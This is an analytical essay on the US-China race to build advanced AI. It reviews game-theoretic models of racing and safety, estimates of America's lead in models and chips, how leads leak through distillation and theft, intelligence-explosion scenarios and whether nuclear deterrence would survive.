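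Someone who supports racing purely for survival, and who thinks racing adds five points of risk, must therefore believe that a Chinese victory would be at least 25 points more dangerous than an American one, or that racing improves America's chances by much more than 20 points. An opponent who cares only about survival needs to believe only that racing adds more than two points, which is a modest claim. But an opponent who agrees that a Chinese-led world is half as good must believe that racing adds more than 10.5 points, which would more than double the risk from an American victory.

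The sum also takes $d$ and $x$ as given, but both depend on what China does. If China speeds up in response, America's chances improve by less and the added risk is larger.

### How a follower's fear limits the leader's caution

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

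A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works. Here $e$ is enmity, which measures how bad the team thinks it is for a rival to win. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Counting a Chinese-led world as half as good as an American-led one, as in the survival sum, is the same as having an enmity of 0.5.

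Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below $s - \Delta$. That level is also the chance that the follower's rushed AI would work, so overtaking is worth at most $s - \Delta$ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

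$s(1 - e) \geq s - \Delta$, which simplifies to $s \leq \Delta / e$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses

$s = \min(1, \Delta / e)$

Under the paper's formula, a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.5 when enmity is 0.4. If the lead grows to 0.3 but enmity rises to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls to 0.375, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 62.5%.

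A lead of 1 here is the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution, not a number of months, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of that advantage. In any units, a bigger lead helps only if it grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. In the example, the larger lead would have made the leader more careful as long as enmity stayed below 0.6. American export controls might well increase both the lead and enmity.

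Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the follower's. If that carries over to the real rivalry, America's room for caution depends much more on China's fear of an American victory than on America's fear of a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to share the benefits of AI and not to interfere in China's affairs would then make the race safer, provided China believed it. Announcing a goal of unchallenged global dominance would make the race more dangerous.

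### The number of rivals and what they know

Armstrong and his co-authors also consider races with more teams, and races in which the teams know less. The risks of disaster below come from their formulas, with enmity set to its maximum of 1 and capabilities that can differ by up to twice the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
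| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The size of these numbers means little, because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, but the differences between them are more interesting. Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability and each team is less likely to win if it is careful. But extra teams lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

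More information also raises the risk here, because teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. But it lowers the risk when enmity is lower and capabilities are closer together. If enmity and the gap in capabilities are both half as large as in the table, two teams that know each other's capabilities as well as their own face a risk of about 42%, compared with 56% if each knows only its own.

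This matters for Kreps's argument that rivals should track one another's progress. Openness could reduce fear, but two hostile governments could also learn from it that they are nearly tied.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the answer depends on how decisive a small advantage is. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. In theirs, luck plays a part, and state $i$ with score $k_i$ beats state $j$ with probability

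$\dfrac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and $m$ is decisiveness. If $m$ is 1, a state that is 0.2 ahead wins about 55% of the time. If $m$ is 10, it wins about 88% of the time. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a state can then greatly improve its chance of winning by reducing safety a little.

In their worked example, with an enmity of 0.9, letting states see each other's capabilities makes them safer unless $m$ is above 6. When $m$ is 6, a state that is 0.2 ahead wins about 77% of the time. Openness is therefore a better idea if AI progress is uncertain and gradual than if a lead of a few weeks would decide the race, so Kreps's proposal works best if an intelligence explosion isn't about to start.

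They illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the number of Soviet long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. When it learned in 1961 that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret from 1971 and didn't set off a race, although it was on bad terms with both superpowers.

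The cases show that what a government believes about its rival can matter more than the truth, which could also apply to American estimates of how close China is. The cases are weaker evidence for the model itself, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and building a thousand missiles is different from skipping safety tests.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by running dangerous tests along the way. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because the other may cause a disaster anyway. In the version where nobody knows anyone's capability, with an enmity of 0.9 and both sides' precautions counting equally, each side chooses 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered. Including the loser's risk is probably closer to how AI development works, since a company can lose control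 of a system without finishing first.

### When a follower gambles

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead never makes the leader less careful if enmity stays the same. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found that a larger lead can be dangerous even then. It models a race between two states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can deploy a version of the technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. More powerful versions are more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

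The difference from the earlier model is that a follower always has some chance of winning if it deploys early. A simplified version of its choice shows when that chance is tempting. Losing costs the follower $e$, a disaster costs it 1, and winning costs nothing. Suppose it expects to lose for certain if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a 40% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing anyway. Deploying is better if

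$0.1 + 0.5e < e$

and so if enmity is above 0.2. If its chance of winning is only 5%, enmity has to be above about 0.67 before gambling makes sense.

A follower that is far behind tends not to gamble, because it has little hope of winning. A follower that is only moderately hostile waits, because losing isn't bad enough to justify the risk. Stafford and colleagues find that a clear lead is safer than a tie in both cases. The most dangerous case is a very hostile follower whose technology is behind but good enough to win. If it caught up, the risk of disaster would fall, because it could compete with a version of the technology it understood better. The leader may also deploy earlier than it would like, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

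Anthropic's favourable scenario, in which China is 12 to 24 months behind, would be safer than a close race if China either had no realistic way to win or could accept losing. It might be more dangerous if Chinese leaders thought they were about to lose everything but still had one decent chance. In that case, American policy that pushed China from level to somewhat behind could make things worse, even if pushing it far behind would make them better.

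The model has only three levels of knowledge, and Stafford and colleagues warn against overgeneralizing its results. They don't recommend helping China catch up. Reducing enmity looks like a better policy in their model, because higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster, whatever the gap.

In the paper's model, safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Above that, there is a safer outcome in which the follower holds back, and above about 20% the leader can hold back as well. A discovery that cut the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster, because both states would then deploy their most powerful version.

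This is a problem for the proposal by Rendall and colleagues to share alignment research, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. When states are very hostile to each other, they may deploy dangerous systems whatever happens, and making those systems safer then simply reduces the risk. The more hostile one thinks the United States and China are, the stronger the case for sharing. Stafford and colleagues suggest that with less hostile rivals, it may sometimes be better not to share the research until it has made a large difference to safety.

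### Does a worse catastrophe make anyone stop?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race has started, believing the catastrophe would be worse does not make countries race less.

A stripped-down version of the argument goes like this. Let $V$ be the value of deploying AGI first, $q$ the chance that a rushed deployment ends in catastrophe, and $D$ the harm the catastrophe does to each side. Deploying first is worth

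$(1 - q)V - qD$

If a country waits and its rival deploys just as hastily, the country wins nothing but still faces the same risk of catastrophe, so waiting is worth $-qD$. Deploying is better by $(1 - q)V$. This doesn't depend on $D$, so the choice is the same whether the catastrophe would kill a thousand people or everyone. Tan concludes that a greater catastrophe enlarges what he calls the "suicide region", in which countries deploy even though they expect to be worse off for it. He also predicts that smaller disasters along the way won't stop them.

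The cancellation depends on the risk being the same whether or not the country waits. If waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe to $q'$, because the rival then takes more care or also waits, deploying is better only if

$(1 - q)V > (q - q')D$

If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as victory is good, restraint is the better choice even when it lowers the risk by just one percentage point. The argument therefore depends on whether one country's restraint affects the total danger at all, and Tan assumes that the rival accelerates by default. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, which considers the decision before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

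Tan proposes to make whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the harm, and to share the winner's prize. Sharing the prize would also reduce enmity, since a country that gets a share loses less by coming second.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more optimistic. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. What happens depends on how large the lead is, how much the winner gains and how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. They find four possible outcomes:

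- If the catastrophe is bad enough, each country pauses whatever the other does.
- If it is somewhat less bad, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.
- If leaders fear their rival's victory more than the catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- If one country is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

The last outcome suggests a problem for the lead-time argument, because the leader's caution gives the follower its opportunity. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. The paper cites open letters and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly think losing control of AI would do great harm. But the model is about what governments believe,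 and Trump dismisses the danger.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how bad the danger might have to be before competitors stop voluntarily. The competitors are two firms that want only to maximise profits, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

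If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. If it is intermediate, racing and pacing can both last, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is high, only pacing can last. Their conclusion is more hopeful than Tan's partly because firms in their model can pause and restart at any time, so a firm that slows down for a while doesn't necessarily lose everything.

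However, self-interest is a weak safeguard even here. Suppose the firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race together. If safety research advances at half their maximum speed and they keep pace with it, their profits grow by only 5%. For firms that start level with the threshold, pacing together is more profitable than racing together only if racing carries a risk equivalent to at least about 5% a year. Even then, each firm might do better by cheating. A company that counted only its own profits would accept a 4% annual chance of destroying everything. Governments and real companies presumably care about more than that, and Fudenberg and Koh note that this would make pacing easier.

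### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who argue that nobody can stop racing usually treat AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would rather hold back together than race each other. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. The table shows what one side gets in each game, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

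| Game and choice | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 3 | 2 |

The games differ only in whether racing alone is better or worse than mutual restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth one point more whatever the other side does, so trust is useless. In the trust dilemma, let $q$ be the chance that the other side holds back. Restraint pays if

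$4q + 1(1 - q) \geq 3q + 2(1 - q)$

which is true when $q$ is at least 50%. A government wouldn't need certainty, though it would need to think restraint at least as likely as not.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Even the winner would risk war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home, so a government that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to race. They also think mutual restraint has a much larger benefit than the table above shows. In their example, it is worth 10 to each side, while a mutual race is worth 1. Their table seems to swap the two sides' payoffs when only one races, but their text implies that the racer gets 2 and the other side gets 0. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the other side is more than about 11% likely to hold back, so even imperfect inspections could provide enough assurance for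 both sides to choose it.

Their conclusion depends on how dangerous it would be to race alone. Suppose a government values dominance at 1, the present balance of power at 0.8 and a catastrophe at 0. It prefers mutual restraint to racing alone if it thinks racing alone would have more than a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it thinks the chance is 10%, it prefers to race alone and is in a prisoner's dilemma.

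This is in tension with the lead-time argument. A country that raced alone would have a large lead and no rival to hurry it. If a large lead makes AI much safer, racing alone is quite attractive, and the game looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. The game looks more like a trust dilemma if racing alone would still be very dangerous, but then a lead is also worth less. People who believe that a comfortable lead would solve most of the safety problem should therefore expect getting both sides to hold back to be harder.

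*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends modeling the race as a prisoner's dilemma, using a formula in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The paper argues that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misalignment is a later one. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe, and the result that each country should race follows directly from assuming that countries care only about relative capability. The formula may still describe how some officials think.

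Competitors in a prisoner's dilemma can avoid racing if the competition lasts long enough. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can persuade competitors to hold back now, because whoever speeds up loses the benefit of the other's restraint. This works only if each can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a cheat could build a lead before anyone responded. In a trust dilemma, two countries that would both rather stop can keep racing indefinitely if neither trusts the other.

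### Should near-equals race less?

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 convinced many Americans that China had nearly caught up and that America had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in the Lawfare article *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that it was a reason for the two countries to cooperate instead.

They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, should probably run. But if both runners are at the starting line and could agree to cancel the race, doing so seems much better. They argue that a country that might well lose similarly has more to gain from an agreement than one that is almost certain to win.

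If, for example, dominating the world is worth 1 to a country, being dominated is worth −4 and an agreement is worth 0, the country should race only when its chance of winning is above 80%. At 50%, racing is worth −1.5. The same reasoning implies that a country with a very large lead should race, at least if it ignores the danger of losing control. Someone who thinks America is far ahead can therefore accept the argument and still want to race.

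Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI has "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. A country whose AI is 5% better might gain 5% more economic output, while one whose AI is 10% better might gain 20%. They reply that momentum is a reason for a country to race harder when it is already ahead. Near a tie, each step brings the least benefit, and the rival can cancel it by taking the same step.

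This reply seems right if the rival matches every step. If it doesn't, the early steps are valuable because they lead to the later ones, and a government might race because it hopes its rival will be slow to respond. That hope is more tempting if progress is secret.

Goldstein and Salib's argument also seems to conflict with the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, in which competitors are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close. But those models mostly describe what happens when each side chooses for itself, while Goldstein and Salib assume that the two sides can agree to stop. Near-equals have the most to gain from an agreement and the strongest reason to rush if they can't get one. So news that China is catching up makes an agreement more valuable, but also makes holding back alone more dangerous for America.

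Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a different kind of bargain, in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, this prevents a race only if the gap between them is of intermediate size. Goldstein and Salib would prefer to remove the gap with a joint laboratory that America and China control equally. If the laboratory replaced competing projects, it would also reduce the number of teams, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend in most situations.

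### Companies, theft and learning

Most of these models treat each country as a single competitor, so they leave out the pressure that American companies put on one another. Applying the formula for the leader's safety to each rival separately gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose an American company has a lead of 0.3 over its closest Chinese rival, whose enmity is 0.6, and a lead of 0.02 over another American company, whose enmity is only 0.1. The company could choose a safety level of 0.5 if it faced only the Chinese rival, but the American rival limits it to 0.2. Competition at home could therefore be the greater danger, even though losing to another American company is much less frightening than losing to a foreign power. In this example, a larger national lead wouldn't raise the company's safety level.

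Theft and copying let a follower gain from the leader's progress. Armstrong and colleagues leave this out of their model by giving each team a fixed capability. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets about 81% of its progress from methods that spread from the leader. The more China resembles that follower, the stronger the earlier objection that American racing also speeds China up. Stafford and colleagues also worry that spying could make a follower that is too weak to gamble strong enough to try.

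The simplest models also assume that precautions only slow a team down, although developers learn about safety as they go. In Gan's model, that knowledge accumulates. With his numbers, a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds. This makes pausing more valuable than in the simplest models, because a country that stops building more powerful AI can keep learning how to control it.

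But Gan also finds that caution by the leader alone can make the world less safe. In his example, limiting the monthly risk that the leader's AI may pose makes the leader's own development safer but raises the risk to the world if the follower keeps racing. The limit slows the leader mainly in the last stages, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up with very capable systems of its own. Restricting the follower's research, or the spread of methods to it, gives the leader more time. This supports Amodei's combination of pacing at home and export controls abroad.

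The example starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan takes from a scenario rather than from evidence. It also assumes that the follower learns half as much as the leader from the same safety research. This amounts to assuming that the world would be less safe if China finished first, and the result of the survival calculation depends on the same assumption.

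## How far ahead America is and whether being first would be decisive

How much a lead can do for safety or dominance depends on how long it is. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, and none covers companies' unreleased models.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to measure how many months the best open-weight model was behind the world's best model. The lag averaged four months between January and May, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

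This method is generous to the open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from resampled test results and treats an open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model had to score higher outright, the gap would be six months. The average difference in scores was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other. So the same data can support a lead of four months or more than eight, depending on how the gap is measured.

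Epoch AI also compares open models with closed ones, not China with America. For early 2026 this makes little difference, because Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai made the strongest open models in its data, and the leading closed models were American. But Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models proprietary. If they are, this comparison will increasingly overstate America's lead.

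Two other problems make the lead look too small. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. American companies also don't always release their best models. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026.

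The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. In November 2025, it had called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American ones. CAISI has an interest in the results, because its job includes helping to advance American leadership in AI, as it notes in an earlier report on DeepSeek. However, its eight-month estimate agrees well with the private tests. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, in which open models were about seven months behind.

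News reports from the autumn seem to contradict each other. In early October, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the lead had fallen to 3%, from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The lead was measured on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. A gap in scores is hard to convert into months, and it tends to shrink as both sides approach full marks. If 100 is a perfect score, DeepSeek's model still lost about 14% more marks than Anthropic's. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

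By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was describing a widening gap. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Some of this difference comes from tests recently added to the index on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The article's headline figure of nine months is a projection of what could happen if American companies manage to stop distillation.

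The fairest estimate of America's lead at the end of 2026 is probably six to eight months, though four or nine would also be reasonable. That is well short of the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's favourable scenario and the two years that Aschenbrenner thought would allow a comfortable pause.

### Chips, electricity and efficiency

America has a much bigger lead in compute than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study which estimates that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls, so it has a reason to pick figures that support its case.

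Huawei's share could halve without its output falling, if Nvidia's output doubled. The comparison also leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented abroad, which is probably one reason the estimated advantage in compute is 11 to 1 rather than 25 or 50 to 1.

China will find it hard to close the gap by making more of its own chips. According to Anthropic, Chinese manufacturers have no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

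A follower can apparently get close to a recent frontier model with a small fraction of the compute, which may help explain why an elevenfold compute advantage hasn't produced a lead of more than a few months. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. It estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as many for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier, and that xAI used about 86 times as many for Grok 4. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index, GPT-5 scored 150 and Grok 4 scored 147. Epoch AI labels the two American compute figures speculative, and distillation may explain part of Moonshot's success.

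Following is easier than leading, though, because the leader also needs compute to discover new methods. Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model a country can run. This could become the more important limit if AI does most AI research, since a country with 11 times the compute could run about 11 times as many copies of an equally efficient AI researcher.

Chinese developers have also obtained American chips. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia. American law restricted the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting.

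The US Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on renting, and the early effects suggest that chips do matter. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that data centres elsewhere in Asia now have spare computing power.

Legal sales would help China too. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Some people favour selling them anyway because they think China would then put less effort into making its own. The executive dismissed that idea, but DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips gives it some support, and Bloomberg Intelligence attributes part of China's recent progress to researchers who have learned to get more out of domestic hardware. The controls may therefore widen the gap for some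 years while also speeding up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that eventually closes it.

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that power and industrial capacity could become the main limits on AI. They claim that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. This looks overstated, since by Aschenbrenner's figure China took ten years to add that much. Even at that rate, China can expand its power supply much faster than America can. But AI needs chips as well as electricity, so this advantage will matter most if China solves its chip problem.

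### How a lead leaks

A rival can catch up by learning what the leader learned, by copying what its models do, or by stealing the models. Ideas spread most easily. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Chinese and American developers also learn from each other's open models. According to Arbel and Tokson, DeepSeek based some versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly then set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had trained R1.

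Keeping a method secret doesn't necessarily stop competitors from catching up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and knowing that can help a developer avoid a lot of dead ends. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

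Some technological leads do last. A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft for decades, and so have the makers of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to the money, factories and practical know-how required, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm. By that reasoning, America's lead in chips should last longer than its lead in models, which fits the evidence so far.

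The evidence on distillation is more direct. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek's V3 also repeatedly called itself ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. This evidence doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from copying, and some imitation could be accidental, because the internet contains a lot of text that ChatGPT wrote.

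American companies are now making distillation harder by detecting suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning, so the gap between the United States and China over the next year will help show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. If the nine-month projection comes true, distillation may have advanced them by three months or more. But new limits on renting chips began at about the same time, so the effects of the two changes will be difficult to separate.

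Theft could do more damage, but there is less public evidence about it. Arbel and Tokson mention one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company. They don't say that the data included model weights, and they think other breaches may have gone unnoticed. They argue that private data centres are easier targets than the government facilities that hold nuclear secrets, which agrees with the RAND experts Brundage cites.

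A country that stole the weights of America's best model would immediately have a model just as good, however far behind it had been. It would still need chips to run the model, and it might not know how to train the next one. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. This seems more likely if the advantage comes mainly from having the best weights than if it depends more on how many copies a country can run.

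### Technologies without a winner

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that most technologies don't give a decisive advantage to whoever develops them first. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. Cars and computers spread in much the same way. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either has them or doesn't. But when America built stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes that were only somewhat worse. Alexander thought AI would usually be like the bomber, so a country two years behind would have worse AI but would not be helpless.

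He allowed for one case in which the race would be real. If AI reached a threshold and then improved itself without limit, China could go overnight from being six months ahead to having starships. He doubted this would happen, because the need for compute would slow the improvement. But he argued that anyone who does expect it should be extremely worried about alignment, because nobody could correct the faults of one version before a vastly more capable one replaced it. He was objecting to people who dismiss alignment on the grounds that AI is an ordinary technology, then reject any delay on the grounds that America has to win.

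This is a good argument against that combination of views, but there are many possibilities between a slightly better bomber and starships by morning, and Mythos Preview is one of them. Anthropic says the model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built it first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws. Being a few months ahead was clearly valuable, even though the advantage would have faded as rivals built similar models and defenders fixed their software.

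Arbel and Tokson also think a lead is worth having, but they don't think it could settle anything by itself. They argue that AI has no finish line, so a country could make its lead permanent only by using it against its rival. It would have to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. If they are right, people who talk about winning for good should explain which of these they have in mind. Aschenbrenner comes closest to an answer with his offer to share the benefits of AI, but even that depends on China knowing it couldn't resist.

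### Six months at ten times the pace

The best reply to Alexander and to Arbel and Tokson is that a month's lead could matter more if AI does AI research. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely", ten times the normal pace, if nobody agrees to slow down.

Suppose America is six months ahead of China, and each country's AI progress speeds up once its AI can take over AI research. America reaches that point six months before China. The table shows how long it would take, at today's pace, to cover the gap between them.

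| What happens once AI takes over AI research | Gap 6 months later | Gap 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continues at today's pace | 6 months | 6 months |
| Progress becomes ten times faster and stays that fast | 5 years | 5 years |
| Progress becomes ten times faster, but only until it has produced three years' worth of advances | 3.2 years | 6 months |
| Progress becomes ten times faster, then doubles in speed every six months | 7 years | 14 years |

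At today's pace of AI progress, a six-month lead over China gives America slightly better models. If progress were ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. OpenAI took a little over three years to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. In a contest between hackers, for example, a country with the equivalent of GPT-4 would be in a very weak position against one with GPT-5.5.

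Arbel and Tokson expect something like the third row. They point out that technologies usually run into diminishing returns, and that each further improvement in AI has required a much larger increase in resources. The leader would then have a few months before the follower made its own burst of progress and caught up. They say a lasting advantage would need exponential growth, as in the last row, where the gap doubles every six months.

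But the table may understate the danger to the follower, because it assumes that both countries speed up equally. If China's smaller supply of chips allowed only a fivefold speed-up, it would be seven and a half years behind after a year, and the gap would still be growing. A permanent difference in speed is therefore enough for a durable lead, even without exponential growth, and America's advantage in compute could create that difference. This is close to Anthropic's claim that a lead in chips compounds into a lead in AI.

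Leakage helps the country that is behind catch up, but it helps less when progress is fast. DeepSeek took four months to release a rival to o1. If copying still took four months when progress was ten times faster, the copy would be behind by more than three years of progress at today's pace. But Chinese AI would presumably speed up the copying too, and stolen weights would take no time to copy. Security would therefore matter much more during an intelligence explosion than it does now.

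Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Amodei's report that AI began to speed up its own development around the summer of 2026 makes the first row less plausible, but doesn't show that a tenfold speed-up will follow. Alexander's warning about control also applies, in a milder form, to all the faster cases. If AI development ran at ten times today's pace, a company that spent six months checking its systems would need to understand five years' worth of changes, unless it stopped making changes during the check.

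### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

A five-year lead in AI wouldn't necessarily mean a five-year lead in weapons, and even a large lead in weapons might not be decisive against a nuclear power. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm any enemy system, and quotes a comparison with the conquistadors and the Aztecs. But unlike the Aztecs, China has nuclear weapons and could destroy American cities.

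In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon defends the case for nuclear deterrence. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's far greater wealth and thousands of extra warheads haven't changed this, so he doubts that wealth from AI would.

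To escape nuclear deterrence, a country with superintelligence would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. If the rival has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives. Fearon doubts that an attacker could trust its own estimate of these odds without a rehearsal.

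The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that the weapons would fail independently, since a cyberattack on the command system could disable all of them at once. Fearon would keep command systems off networks and protect the remaining radio links with encryption and printed code tables. He adds that an attack would probably disable command systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

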